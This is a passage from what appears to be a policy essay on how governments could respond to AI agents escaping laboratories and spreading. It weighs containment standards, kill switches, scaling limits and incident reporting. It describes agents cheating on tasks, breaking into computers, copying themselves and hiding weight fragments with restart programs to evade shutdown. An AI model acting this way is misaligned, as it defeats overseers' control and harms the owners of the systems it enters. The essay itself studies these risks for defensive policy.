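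There is real evidence for the first step. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train models to solve problems by whatever means they can find, and quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. The later steps are less certain. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that agents could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would probably require. That judgment came five months before the Hugging Face break-in, so it may already be out of date. An agent inside a laboratory may be able to skip the third step, since it already runs on the company's computers.

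Breaking any of the five steps might have prevented the outbreak that just happened. The harder part of the root-cause test is whether a measure would prevent similar outbreaks, which depends on how many ways around it an agent has. Suppose an agent can try 20 poorly defended systems and has an independent 10% chance of getting into each. Its chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Patching half of them lowers this only to 65%. Patching is still worth doing because it also keeps out human attackers, but the next agent would look for other flaws.

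The table sorts the main proposals this way. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

| Measure | Step | What it can do | What it can't do | Mostly treats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case before training | 1 | Make a developer justify a risky run | Show for certain what a model will be able to do | Cause |
| Limit on scaling | 1 | Prevent more capable models | Affect existing models | Cause |
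| Independent audit | 1, 2 | Find weak tests and poor containment | Fix what it finds | Cause, if someone acts on it |
| Developer liability | 1, 2 | Make carelessness expensive | Work if nobody can identify the developer | Cause |
| Containment standard | 2 | Keep agents inside training and tests | Affect published weights | Cause, for laboratory outbreaks |
| Protection of weights | 2 | Prevent theft and self-copying | Recall a copy | Cause, for laboratory outbreaks |
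| Hobbyist-agent ban | 2, 3 | Reduce careless use of open models | Stop laboratories or determined criminals | Symptom, unless hobbyists are the main source |
| Agent identification | 3, 5 | Trace operators who comply | Trace agents with stolen identities | Symptom |
| Platform takedown | 3 | Remove accounts and easy downloads | Delete copies people already have | Symptom |
| Patching | 4 | Close known ways in | Close unknown ones | Symptom |
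| Shutdown duty | 5 | Stop agents on known machines | Find copies elsewhere | Symptom |

### Training, containment and release

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why governments would do better to act before a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but a few can run it afterwards. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves copies on many machines, and nobody yet knows how to prove that a developer has deleted them all.

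A safety case is hardest to write before training. Barnett points out that nobody knows then what the system will be able to do, so the case would have to rest on forecasts and on tests of smaller models. Regulators would need to check it again during training. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach, in which developers commit to precautions that apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, and test for that level at set intervals.

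A containment standard fits the Hugging Face break-in better than any other measure in the table. OpenAI had meant to isolate many of its agents, but they got out. A useful standard would require testers to let capable agents try to escape before the real experiment begins, because reviewing the design on paper could easily miss the same gaps OpenAI missed.

None of this helps once a developer has published a dangerous model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which models broke into computers and copied themselves, and every model that completed the whole process is publicly available. It adds that an agent acting on its own initiative faces more obstacles than one that a person has deliberately set loose. An outbreak involving an open-weights model may therefore begin with a criminal, who would ignore a ban on hobbyists. The developer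 can prevent this only before publishing the model.

### After the escape

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) proposes strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance work websites. These checks are better than a register of hobbyists because they cover places where an escaped agent might look for resources, regardless of who built the agent. But an agent with stolen credentials could pass the checks, and one that takes over other people's machines might not need to rent any.

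Identification also matters for liability. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes grouping an agent's copies in a legal entity called an A-corp, so that a court would not have to decide whether the copies share goals. The proposal works only while the copies stay inside that entity, so it suits ordinary commercial agents better than escaped ones. Identification is more useful to defenders inside a company. Security specialists interviewed for IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving every agent its own identity and narrow permissions that staff can revoke.

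Detection is the weakest part of the existing rules. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most reporting duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 begin only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, the theft or escape of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the copy may be anywhere. The paper proposes requiring immediate escalation when weights leave the developer's systems or the developer loses control of a model, much as countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization.

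When they tried their framework on ten incidents, the one they had classed as a loss of control received only an "alert," the middle rating. Officials who receive such an alert would still have to decide whether to act, probably with little information.

A shutdown duty works best in the first hours. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis say that shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward if they are confined to data centers, but that tracking down escaped ones could be effectively impossible. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, "You'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The duty therefore depends on fast detection. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026), Bill Gates has called a kill switch "not enough" and asked for continuous automated monitoring. The AI Kill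 Switch Act would also not apply to a laboratory escape like OpenAI's because, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to third parties.

### How the source changes the ranking

The result of the formula from the first section, s × c × (1 − d), depends heavily on the source of the outbreak. The numbers in the following two scenarios are invented. In the laboratory scenario, escapes from laboratories account for 80% of the expected harm, and hobbyists and criminals for 10% each. In the open-weights scenario, laboratories account for 10%, hobbyists for 60% and criminals for 30%.

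A hobbyist ban stops 80% of the harm from hobbyists, but half of that harm moves elsewhere. A containment standard stops 60% of the harm from laboratories, and a tenth of that harm moves to countries without the standard.

| Scenario | Hobbyist ban | Containment standard |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories are the main source | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4% | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 43% |
| Open weights are the main source | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 24% | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 5% |

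The ranking of the two measures reverses between the scenarios, so a hobbyist ban is not always worse than a containment standard. Officials who don't know the source of the outbreak can still compare the measures. If the total harm would be the same in both scenarios, the containment standard has the higher expected value whenever the laboratory scenario is more than about 32% likely.

Assuming that the ban would stop 80% of the harm from hobbyists is also generous, because law-abiding hobbyists would stop first. If it stopped only 20%, it would reduce total harm by 6% in the open-weights scenario and 1% in the other scenario. The containment standard would then be the better choice unless officials were almost certain that open weights were the source.

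Even in the open-weights scenario, a ban may not be the best available rule. Another rule could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, and bar them from publishing one that failed. This would cover the harm from criminals as well as hobbyists, so s would be 0.9. If the rule stopped 40% of that harm, but half of what it stopped moved to models published abroad, total harm would fall by 18%. The ban reduces harm by more than that under the generous assumption, but by only a third as much under the other. The testing rule would also require far fewer people to change what they do, though it would not prevent harm from models already published.

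### Is it right to treat the symptom first?

In an emergency, treating the symptom first is often right. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a short period after an escape when a capable system still depends on computers that people can identify and has not yet set up backups. An inquiry into the cause would take months, and by then the chance to contain the system would be gone. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. They are easy to reset, so a false alarm does relatively little harm. Shutting down power grids is a last resort in his plan, since it could harm billions of people.

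Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralizing it. A contained agent might have hidden pieces of its weights on people's home devices, along with a program that restarts it when news reports show restrictions easing. If officials lift the restrictions before removing the threat, the outbreak could resume. Emergency containment therefore gives officials time to remove the threat, and its value depends on how they use that time.

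The argument against measures that treat the symptom is that they can use up the political will for rules that address the cause. Once a government has banned something, the public may feel safer and legislators may move on. Zhang and colleagues compare prevention to building codes that require fire resistance, and emergency response to fire escapes. A city needs both, but it might put off an expensive building code after installing cheap fire escapes.

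The evidence for this comes mostly from analogy. After the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, governments took nine years to agree on a treaty limiting other uses. Nobody can show that the ban caused the delay, because the science was also unsettled and manufacturers resisted. An early measure could even help if it gave officials the staff and information they needed for the next one.

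Treating the symptom seems most likely to distract from the cause when the first measure looks like a complete answer. An order to suspend agents that are attacking other computers is plainly temporary and can apply to a laboratory or a hobbyist. A general ban on hobbyist agents looks more permanent and makes hobbyists look like the culprits, so it would probably do more to reduce the pressure on everyone else. The ban would be a reasonable emergency step only if investigators had evidence that the outbreak was spreading through hobbyists' machines.

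### Would an outbreak slow the race?

Many people expect a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, to persuade AI developers and governments to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that it would not. Two rivals are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. V is the value of winning, I is the cost of deploying, and π is the chance that the system is safe. D is the loss to each side if it is not, and S is the share of the prize that the loser gets. Their expected payoffs are:

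leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the term containing D is the same in both lines. It cancels when a developer compares leading with following, and the developer deploys first if:

V > I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

Suppose I is 10, π is 0.8, D is 100 and the loser gets nothing. Each side will race if the prize is worth more than 12.5, however bad the catastrophe would be. A developer that compared deploying with doing nothing would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 37.5. Between 12.5 and 37.5, both sides race even though the winner's expected payoff is negative. Tan calls this range the suicide region. If a warning shot convinces everyone that D is really 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5.

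Mistrust makes the problem worse. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 70% chance, then with D at 100 it should race however small the prize, because it expects winning to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

The model assumes two identical sides, a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and equal losses from a catastrophe. Its result also depends heavily on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will deploy. With a prize of 20 and D at 100, leading is worth −14 and following is worth −20, so each side prefers to lead. If both held back, each would get zero. Tan acknowledges a rival model from the research organization RAND, in which mutual restraint can last if the harm from unsafe AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins, and that developers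 are already racing.

Tan treats a warning shot as news about the size of a disaster, but an escape would also show developers how poorly they control their systems. That could lower π, which does not cancel out. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for both sides, the prize needed to justify racing would double to 25. OpenAI delayed some frontier training after the Hugging Face attack, which is slight evidence against the strictest reading of the model, though a delay is a much smaller step than leaving the race.

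The model is more useful for working out what a rule has to change. Tan proposes that developers put up money before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a liability of 20 would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 17.5. Removing the problem completely would take a liability of twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits nobody could afford. Guaranteeing the loser a quarter of the prize would raise the threshold to 25. Tan's penalty applies at deployment and would not have covered OpenAI's tests, so a regulator would also need to apply it to dangerous training runs and experiments.

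### Are limits on scaling overbroad?

A limit on scaling acts on the first step and could prevent outbreaks of every later kind, but it may also be the most overbroad measure in the table. Large training runs have produced many useful models, and no government can yet tell which run will produce a dangerous one. A general limit would delay medical and scientific uses along with the harm, leaving people who would have benefited worse off, even if they never know it.

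The supporting rules in Barnett's plan could also restrict universities and hobbyists, even though the policy is aimed at frontier laboratories. Governments would move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and restrict research that makes training more efficient. They could enforce the research restrictions by regularly interviewing researchers about their work. Barnett also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and having them rent computing power instead.

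A limit on large training runs alone would soon miss dangerous models. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, developers could reach the same ability with a hundredth of the computing in between 13 months and just over four years. Governments would therefore have to keep lowering the limit or slow the research.

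Barnett's best defense is that people can recover from a delay but may never be able to recall a dangerous model. His plan would also let people keep using existing models and do small or narrow training runs. The steps he recommends now, such as tracking chips and requiring developers to report capabilities, would not stop anyone from training a model. He and Kyler (2026), in *Legislation to control AI is promising*, both think restraint would have to be international, since training could otherwise move abroad.

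A conditional limit would address the cause better than a permanent cap or no cap. After a laboratory outbreak, a government could forbid the developer to train anything more capable until outside testers had tried and failed to break the developer's containment. It could apply the same condition to other developers with similar models. This would still burden some careful companies, but they could end the restriction by showing that their precautions work. The limit would help little if the outbreak came from published weights.

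### Preparing for more than the last outbreak

Governments could reduce the guesswork by preparing before an outbreak. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) warn against planning around a few familiar dangers. Twelve of 15 scenarios that the American government once used for national emergency planning concerned terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues instead choose eight deliberately different scenarios for each of four kinds of threat, and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself to a rented server, the government would need someone able to notice, an agency in charge, and a law that let it act.

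Of the abilities rated in the pilot, bringing institutions together quickly was useful in the most scenarios, and containing a deployed system was most often decisive. These results are provisional because the pilot covered only 13 of 65 abilities, each rated at most twice. But this kind of planning would give legislators a better ready-made option than a hobbyist ban.

A government will probably get something wrong in any rule it adopts, so the rule should be easy to correct. An emergency order might expire after 90 days unless officials publish their reasons for renewing it. Officials should have to make a decision by that date, but containment of an agent that is still dangerous should not end automatically. Permanent rules could have longer deadlines and require an expert review before each vote, since the PATRIOT Act's deadlines achieved little on their own.

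Legislators also need to know what happened. Gomez and colleagues point to international aviation rules, under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. An investigator of AI incidents could publish its findings on the same basis, leaving out details that would help attackers. To make these investigations compatible with liability, the law could bar victims from using staff interviews in court but let them use the company's own records.

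Any restriction on agents or open models should exempt people who test them in isolated systems or investigate attacks. The exemption should not depend on the developer's permission. The rules could still require researchers to report dangerous findings privately before publishing them.

The review should compare results with targets set before the rule took effect. Useful measures include how often test agents escape, how long developers take to notice, and what share of copies they can shut down. The number of hobbyist accounts closed would be a poor measure because it tracks enforcement rather than harm. Outbreaks would be too rare for their number to be used alone. If they happened once every five years on average, there would be a 67% chance of none in any two-year period, even if the rule did nothing.
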